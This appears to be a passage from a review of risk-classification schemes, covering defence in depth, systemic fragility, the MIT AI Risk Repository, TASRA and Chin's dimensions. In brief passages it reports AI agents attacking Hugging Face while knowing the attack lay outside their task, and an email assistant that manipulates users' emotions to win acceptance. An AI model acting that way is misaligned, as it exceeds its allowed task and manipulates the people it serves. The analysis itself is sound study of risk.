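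If *c* is 10 per cent, *g* is 20 per cent and *e* is 5 per cent, *p* is 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of the three halves *p* to 0.05 per cent. Lowering *c* by one percentage point, however, reduces *p* to 0.09 per cent, while lowering *e* by one point reduces it to 0.08 per cent, because one point is a larger share of 5 than of 10. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times people could halve each chance with the resources they have.

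They expect that a large budget should usually be split across all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any layer run out. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on a layer halves its chance of failing, and the second $1 billion cuts the remaining chance by a quarter. Spending $1 billion on each layer would lower the risk in the example to 0.0125 per cent. Spending $2 billion on one layer, $1 billion on another and nothing on the third would lower it only to about 0.019 per cent.

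This reasoning applies only to extinction. Someone who also wants to avert deaths in catastrophes that humanity survives has more reason to favour prevention. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 2 per cent. Halving *c* or *g* would halve that chance, but halving *e* would not change it.

The three factors also cannot always be adjusted separately. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, *g* is close to 100 per cent and almost nothing will lower it, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. A measure can strengthen one layer and weaken another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions in a pandemic, which slow the disease but may also slow research on a treatment.

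A more serious problem arises when one background condition weakens every layer at once. They give regional wars as an example, since these can hinder the cooperation on which many defences rely. Suppose the world is cooperative with a probability of 80 per cent and divided with a probability of 20 per cent:

| | Chance of origin | Chance of scaling | Chance of endgame | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
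| Cooperative world | 5% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.0125% |
| Divided world | 30% | 60% | 15% | 2.7% |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.55% |

The averages for the three stages are the same as before, but the chance of extinction is more than five times their product. The formula still works if each later chance is estimated for worlds in which the earlier defences have failed. Those are mostly divided worlds, so the right figures are 40 per cent for scaling and about 14 per cent for the endgame. Almost all the risk comes from divided worlds, so halving their probability would nearly halve the total. In such a case, diplomacy might reduce the risk as much as a large improvement to any single layer.

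### A blackout on three continents

Suppose utilities on three continents control their grids with an AI system from the same supplier. A faulty update makes the system overload and destroy hundreds of large transformers before operators can disconnect it. Replacements take more than a year to build, and a billion people spend months with little or no electricity. The first three rows below use Avin and colleagues' axes, and the others use the stages from "Defence in Depth":

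| Axis | In this blackout | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Electricity, followed by water, food and healthcare | Hand pumps, generators and food stores |
| Spread | An update sent over the internet | Updating one grid at a time |
| Failed prevention | Regulators let every utility rely on one supplier | Rules requiring independent backup controls |
| Origin | Accident, if the supplier knew an update could do this | Testing on a simulated grid |
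| Scaling | Leverage, because one update reaches every grid | Switches that disconnect the AI system quickly |
| Endgame | Extinction is very unlikely, but industry might never fully recover | Spare transformers, and staff who can run a grid by hand |

If a saboteur had planted the fault, the triad's label would change from accident to misuse and the origin from accident to malicious, but most of the last column would stay the same. Spare transformers help after sabotage, a software fault or a solar storm, so a government can buy them without knowing which is most likely. The cause still matters somewhat, because a saboteur might also attack the spares.

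Recovery makes an even bigger difference. Suppose the same update fails in the same way, but the utilities have enough spares and trained staff to restore power within three days. Under the triad, both blackouts would be accidents with structural causes. Bostrom's threshold accounts for recovery, because it counts only losses of output that last more than a decade. But even the longer blackout might not meet that threshold, and his types do not distinguish a society that can repair its grids from one that cannot.

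Recovery could also fail because repair crews need telephones, fuel pumps and records, which themselves need power. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the contingency plan for a power cut on a computer.

### Weaknesses that need only a small push

The faulty update is a small event compared with an asteroid, but it does so much damage because the grids are fragile and alike. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that researchers had focused too much on spectacular events and too little on weaknesses of this kind. They describe existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard, but it threatens a city only if the buildings are weak and stand in an earthquake zone.

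In the blackout, the hazard is the faulty update, the vulnerability is the grids' dependence on identical software and scarce transformers, and the exposure is the connection that lets the update reach them all. The multiplication is less precise than the one for extinction, because Liu and colleagues do not define units for the three terms. It is mainly useful as a reminder that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard.

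Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with human existence, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission, such as the lack of an asteroid defence, or from negligence, as with national grids that are centralized and all alike. People maintain a few on purpose. For example, an intelligence service may leave a flaw in widely used software unrepaired so that it can attack a rival later. This sorting by cause resembles the triad's, but it applies to the weakness instead of the event.

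Vulnerability and exposure are hard to distinguish. Liu and colleagues list electricity grids as vulnerabilities but suggest that global energy markets are exposures, although both can spread failures from one place to another. They also admit that attempts to remove a weakness may create new ones.

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) likewise criticize early work for nearly equating risk with hazard. They argue that much of the danger comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise within the same global system of trade, technology and politics. They do not think this excuses anybody. For example, a small number of companies extract most of the fossil fuel behind climate change, the economy makes this very profitable, and billions of people create the demand. The number of actors responsible therefore depends on which part of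 the system an analyst starts from.

*The fragile world hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) takes the argument about weakness furthest. In Bostrom's urn, the danger comes from drawing a black ball. Manheim adds a fifth type to Bostrom's four, in which people draw only white and grey balls but come to depend on so many of them at once that civilization collapses. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

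He illustrates this with farming. An older family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour if one of these failed. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and one server failure can affect many farms at once. If a system needs all its parts and they fail independently, its chance of failing follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of *N* capable people attacks. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the system's chance of failing that year is about 10 per cent with ten parts and about 63 per cent with 100.

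If each of the 100 parts had an independent, equally reliable backup, a part and its backup would fail together only once in 10,000 years on average, and the system's yearly chance of failure would fall to about 1 per cent. So the hypothesis depends on whether people keep paying for backups. Manheim assumes that technology in at least one critical field will continue to favour efficiency over robustness, that society will not become so rich that it can easily afford robustness, and that some weaknesses will remain hard to find. He accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of these assumptions is false.

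Ordinary business incentives give the first assumption some support. A utility that keeps no spare transformers saves money every year, and its customers may not notice until a disaster. The internet is evidence against the assumption, because engineers designed computer networks to keep working when parts fail. Manheim replies that such designs protect mainly against the faults their engineers expected. That is a good reason to doubt that backups will always be enough, but it is far from showing that collapse is almost certain.

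Bostrom's main remedies would also work poorly in a fragile world. Preventive policing can stop a person from using a forbidden device, but here every device is legal and useful. Governments would do more good by requiring utilities to hold spares and use different suppliers. This would be much less intrusive than the surveillance Bostrom considers for Type-1.

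## AI risk schemes with several axes: the MIT repository and its alternatives

Schemes for global catastrophes leave out small harms, such as a biased hiring decision or a single fraud. A general classification of AI risks has to cover these as well as pandemics and wars, and a single axis rarely separates such different problems well. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to cover the whole range in *The AI Risk Repository*, which describes a database of entries from existing lists of AI risks, maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The team sorts each entry by its cause and by the kind of harm.

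### Building the repository

In April 2024 the team searched academic databases for documents that propose a classification of AI risks. The search, together with references and experts' suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and showed them the most likely matches first. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, having screened 7,945. They kept 43 documents, and experts' later recommendations brought the total to 74. The team left out lists that cover only one industry or one kind of risk.

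Five researchers then copied out the risks, keeping the original wording as far as they could. An entry can be a broad category, such as "privacy risks", or a narrower item within it. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries. The repository is still growing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine new documents and about 200 new entries in December.

To classify the entries, the team started from existing schemes and changed them wherever entries did not fit. For causes, it began with a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which distinguished when an AI system becomes dangerous and whether the cause lies inside or outside it. After three rounds of changes, the team had three axes:

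- **Entity.** A human or an AI system causes the risk through a decision or action.
- **Intent.** The harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing.** The risk occurs before or after deployment, meaning use by customers and not just by developers.

Each axis also has an "other" value for entries that are unclear or fit both main values. On the first axis, this includes harm from interactions between people and AI systems. The crash in Tempe would probably go there, because the software misjudged a pedestrian while the operator was looking at her phone.

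The second classification has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the safety and failures of AI systems. These divide into 24 subdomains. The average document in the collection covers only eight of the subdomains, so a company that relied on just one document could easily miss a whole class of harm.

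The definition of intent is broader than the everyday one. If a company knows that its data centre will pollute a river and builds it anyway, the pollution counts as intentional because the company expected it, even if it would have preferred to avoid it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call similar harm an accident if only a few people caused it. Anyone who compares figures from the two schemes would have to correct for this difference.

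### What the counts measure

The coders found enough information to classify 1,480 entries by cause and 1,506 by domain. AI systems cause 42 per cent of the risks and humans 38 per cent. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35 per cent. Risks occur after deployment in 62 per cent of entries and before it in 13 per cent. The coders labelled the remaining entries on each axis "other".

Intentional harm by humans after deployment is the most common combination, with 18 per cent of entries, followed by unintentional harm by AI systems after deployment, with 14 per cent. These correspond closely to misuse and accident in the triad. Structural risk has no causal code of its own, though the domain classification includes a subdomain for competition between developers or states.

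The percentages show how often risks appear in lists, not how dangerous they are. Slattery and colleagues say the repository does not record likelihood or severity. Yet they suggest that regulators could use training requirements for the share of risks that humans cause and technical standards for the share that AI systems cause. The shares are a poor guide to how much effort each group of risks deserves, because a long list contributes more entries than a short one.

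For example, interactions between AI systems account for 3 per cent of entries and competition for 1 per cent, but competition appears in about 15 documents and interactions in about five.

Nobody has measured how often two coders would give an entry the same code. One reviewer coded each entry and discussed it with the team where necessary. The paper reports 91 per cent agreement between two researchers (21 of 23 records), but this comes from a trial of deciding which documents to include in the collection. Slattery and colleagues call for a test with coders from outside the team, and until someone runs one, small differences between the shares mean little.

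The sparse combinations may be more useful than the averages. Three axes with three values each make 27 combinations, seven of which each contain less than 2 per cent of the entries. One of the seven is intentional harm by an AI system before deployment. The attack on Hugging Face belongs here, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Many lists include deliberate harm by AI systems, but more often after release than before it. A combination can have few entries because the risk is rare or because people have overlooked it, and oversight seems the better explanation in this case.

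### TASRA's decision tree

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI, uses far fewer categories and excludes harms to only a few individuals. It sorts risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately.

They borrow their method from safety engineers, who break a possible failure into branches so that every case ends up somewhere. An analyst starts with a technology that has harmed society and answers up to five questions about its creators, stopping at the first "no":

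| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1: Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2: Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3: Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4: Willful indifference |
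| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5: Criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the case is Type 6, state weaponization.

The "flash crash" of 2010 is an example of Type 1. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, although people could reverse the damage. For Type 2, Critch and Russell imagine a company that generates hate speech to test a filter and accidentally leaks it. Their Type 3 example is an email assistant that learns to make its users nervous, because nervous users accept more of its suggestions. Over several years, many people come to distrust one another. In their Type 4 story, employees suspect that their company's software is gaining users by creating problems for them, but the company leaves it running because it is profitable.

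In the triad, Types 5 and 6 would be misuse, Types 2 and 3 accidents, and Type 1 structural risk. Type 4 separates out the people Krueger worried about, who see a danger and accept it for their own benefit. But it groups a developer that takes a risk out of greed with one that takes it for fear that a less careful rival will win. A fine might deter the first, while the second might also need assurance that its rival will slow down.

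Every societal-scale harm fits somewhere in the tree, partly because Type 1 includes any case without a single accountable creator. Critch and Russell admit that completeness alone is worth little, since sorting all harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be complete but would teach us nothing. They think a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

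Critch later built another tree with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Their paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considers only events in which AI contributes to the killing of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether the deaths resulted from anyone's intent to kill and, if so, whether that intent belonged to states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. An intent to kill a few people is enough, even if the attacker never expected the deaths to spread. In one of their stories, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine, but most of humanity dies. They class this as intentional killing by an institution.

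This second tree is closer to Bostrom's scheme because it separates states from individuals. It still does not show whether ten individuals or ten million could have carried out the attack.

### Seven dimensions and a pathway

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Values | What separates them |
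|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional | Whether the harm is misuse or an accident |
| Competency | Competent, incompetent | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something people want |
| Entity | Humans, AI, a combination | Where the risk comes from |
| Polarity | Single-agent, multi-agent | Whether the harm traces back to one agent or to several interacting |
| Linearity | Linear, non-linear | Whether causes form a simple chain or involve feedback and cascades |
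| Reach | Internalized, externalized | Whether the harm mostly stays with those involved or spills over to others |
| Order | First-order, second-order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect |

The main benefit of Chin's scheme is that it attaches remedies to the values. For example, he recommends checks on customers' identities for intentional harm, capability tests for competent systems, and a method of safety analysis that treats the system as a whole for non-linear risks. An analyst can then code an unfamiliar risk and get a first list of remedies before anyone has studied it.

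Chin codes six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each risk, he also traces a pathway from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences.

In his biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design, which could also help medical researchers. A developer releases the tool, and a malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a dangerous agent. The agent's release is the event, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Early in the pathway, developers could limit what the tool can do. Later, public health measures could make a pandemic less likely or less severe. The pathway shows this difference in timing, which further coding on the seven dimensions would not.

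A pathway can also make a scenario look more certain than it is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. For example, showing that AI could cause a disaster does not show that people would fail to contain it or recover. Chin gives no probabilities and presents each pathway as only one possible scenario.

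Some of his codes are also doubtful. He codes the reach of biological and other mass-casualty attacks as internalized, although most victims of a pandemic would have had nothing to do with the attack. For gradual loss of control, he calls two of the seven dimensions, competency and order, "variable" in the main discussion but lists them as competent and first-order in the summary table.

### Schemes with four classes

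Chin's survey of earlier work includes two much simpler schemes. One, by Hendrycks and co-authors, sorts risks by four proximate causes. Malicious use starts with a person who wants to do harm. In an AI race, competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems. Organizational risks come from accidents that a poor safety culture or a complex system makes more likely. Rogue AIs pursue goals that their developers can't control. The Tempe crash would fit well under organizational risks, since the NTSB traced much of it to Uber's management.

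In 2025, Google DeepMind divided AI risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. Mistakes have no adversary, because the system does not know that its action will cause harm. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

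The distinction between misalignment and mistakes usefully divides the triad's accident category. The July attack on Hugging Face would count as misalignment, because METR found that the agents knew it was outside their task. Unlike "accident", that label would remind engineers to defend against an intruder. But to apply it, someone has to establish what the system knew, which in July required access to its written reasoning.

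### Coding a wave of fraud

To see how the larger schemes differ in use, suppose a company sells an AI service that clones voices for film dubbing. Over a year, thieves use it to phone a million people, imitate their relatives and ask for money.

| Scheme | Likely code | Where coders could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | Human, intentional, after deployment, in the subdomain for fraud and scams | Entity, if AI agents choose the victims and hold the conversations |
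| TASRA | Type 3 if the company did not foresee substantial harm, or Type 4 if it did | Type 5, if the coder considers the thieves instead of the company |
| Chin's dimensions | Intentional, competent, humans, single-agent, linear, externalized, first-order | Reach, if the coder follows Chin's treatment of biological attacks |

The repository's code is the easiest to assign but the least informative, because it puts the fraud in the combination, out of 27, that contains the most risks. Most of the information that identifies the fraud comes from the subdomain.

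TASRA is harder to apply because its questions concern the technology's creators, and here the thieves made the calls, not the creators. A coder could reasonably choose Type 5, because Critch and Russell's discussion of it includes criminals who repurpose a delivery drone to carry explosives. If the thieves had used an obscure research prototype that nobody expected to matter, the case would be Type 2. If they had combined tools from dozens of programmers, it could be Type 1. The victims would lose the same amount in each case, but the defendant in court would be different, or there would be none.

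Chin's dimensions distinguish the theft from its later effects. If people stopped trusting telephone calls and ignored a real emergency warning, the resulting harm would be second-order. But the dimensions do not show that the crime is fraud, because a theft in which the thieves used AI to break into bank accounts could be coded the same way.

### Capable actors and governance

Suppose only 20 gangs know how to run the fraud, and each makes 50,000 calls. Arresting ten gangs would halve the number of calls. If the service were instead so easy to use that 200,000 people made five calls each, arresting ten of them would make almost no difference, and changing the service or the way banks approve payments would work better. Each of the three schemes would give both cases the same codes.

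Two of them, TASRA and Chin's, have features that resemble a count of capable actors but measure something else. TASRA's first question is whether the creators are unified, but a unified company can sell a tool to 20 customers or 20 million. Critch and Tsimerman confirm that the number of humans involved in causing the catastrophe is not a variable in TASRA. Chin's polarity concerns whether several agents interact to cause the harm, so thousands of thieves working separately would still count as single-agent.

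The codes also omit the governance baseline. If every bank began to hold large payments to new recipients for a day, many victims would discover the fraud in time, but the codes would stay the same. The repository has a subdomain for governance failure, which covers inadequate rules and oversight, but this treats weak governance as a separate risk instead of a condition that affects other risks. Coders assign each entry to only one subdomain, so an entry about fraud under weak banking rules has to go under either fraud or governance failure.

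Critch and Russell discuss regulation at length, and Chin lists remedies that need regulators, but neither scheme requires an analyst to record what existing institutions can do. The EU code comes closer, because its sources of risk include the number and motives of possible misusers and the level of human oversight.

### The cost of another axis

One could add the missing information to the repository as two more axes. The first would record whether few or many actors could cause the harm, and the second whether existing institutions could probably stop it. If each axis also had an "other" value, the number of possible combinations would rise from 27 to 243. The 1,480 coded entries would then average about six per combination, down from 55 now, and many combinations would be empty.

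Missing information would be a bigger problem. Coders record only what the original documents state, and only about half of the entries have a definite value on all three existing axes. If a third of those also had a value for how many actors could cause the harm, only about one entry in six would have values on all four axes. Coders could estimate the missing values, but then the database would no longer record only what the documents state.

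More axes also give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree 90 per cent of the time on each axis, independently of the other axes, they would give the same complete code to 73 per cent of entries with three axes, 59 per cent with five and 48 per cent with seven. This matters a great deal to anyone who counts complete combinations, because apparent patterns could come from the coders' habits, but it matters less to someone who searches by a single axis.

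Chin's seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, but his six risks fill at most 31 of them. That count treats each of the nine "variable" entries, out of 42 in his summary table, as covering every possible value. The scheme also gives a cyberattack by humans the same code as a biological attack by humans, because none of the dimensions records whether an attack needs a computer or a laboratory.

A four-class scheme avoids most of these drawbacks. An official can remember "misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks" and use it in a meeting, and the loss of detail may not matter if the purpose is to decide which team should look at a problem. A regulator deciding between arresting fraudsters and changing how banks work, however, needs to know how many people can commit the fraud. By Critch and Russell's own standard, an axis for that number is worth adding, because it would change which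 intervention the regulator chooses.

As in a decision tree, coders could ask about the number of capable actors only where humans intend the harm, which is the case for about 23 per cent of the repository's entries, or some 340. This would raise the number of combinations from 27 to 33, rather than to the 81 needed if coders asked about every entry, but it would miss unintended harms like those of Type-2b. Asking about every risk that humans cause would include these harms and give 45 combinations.
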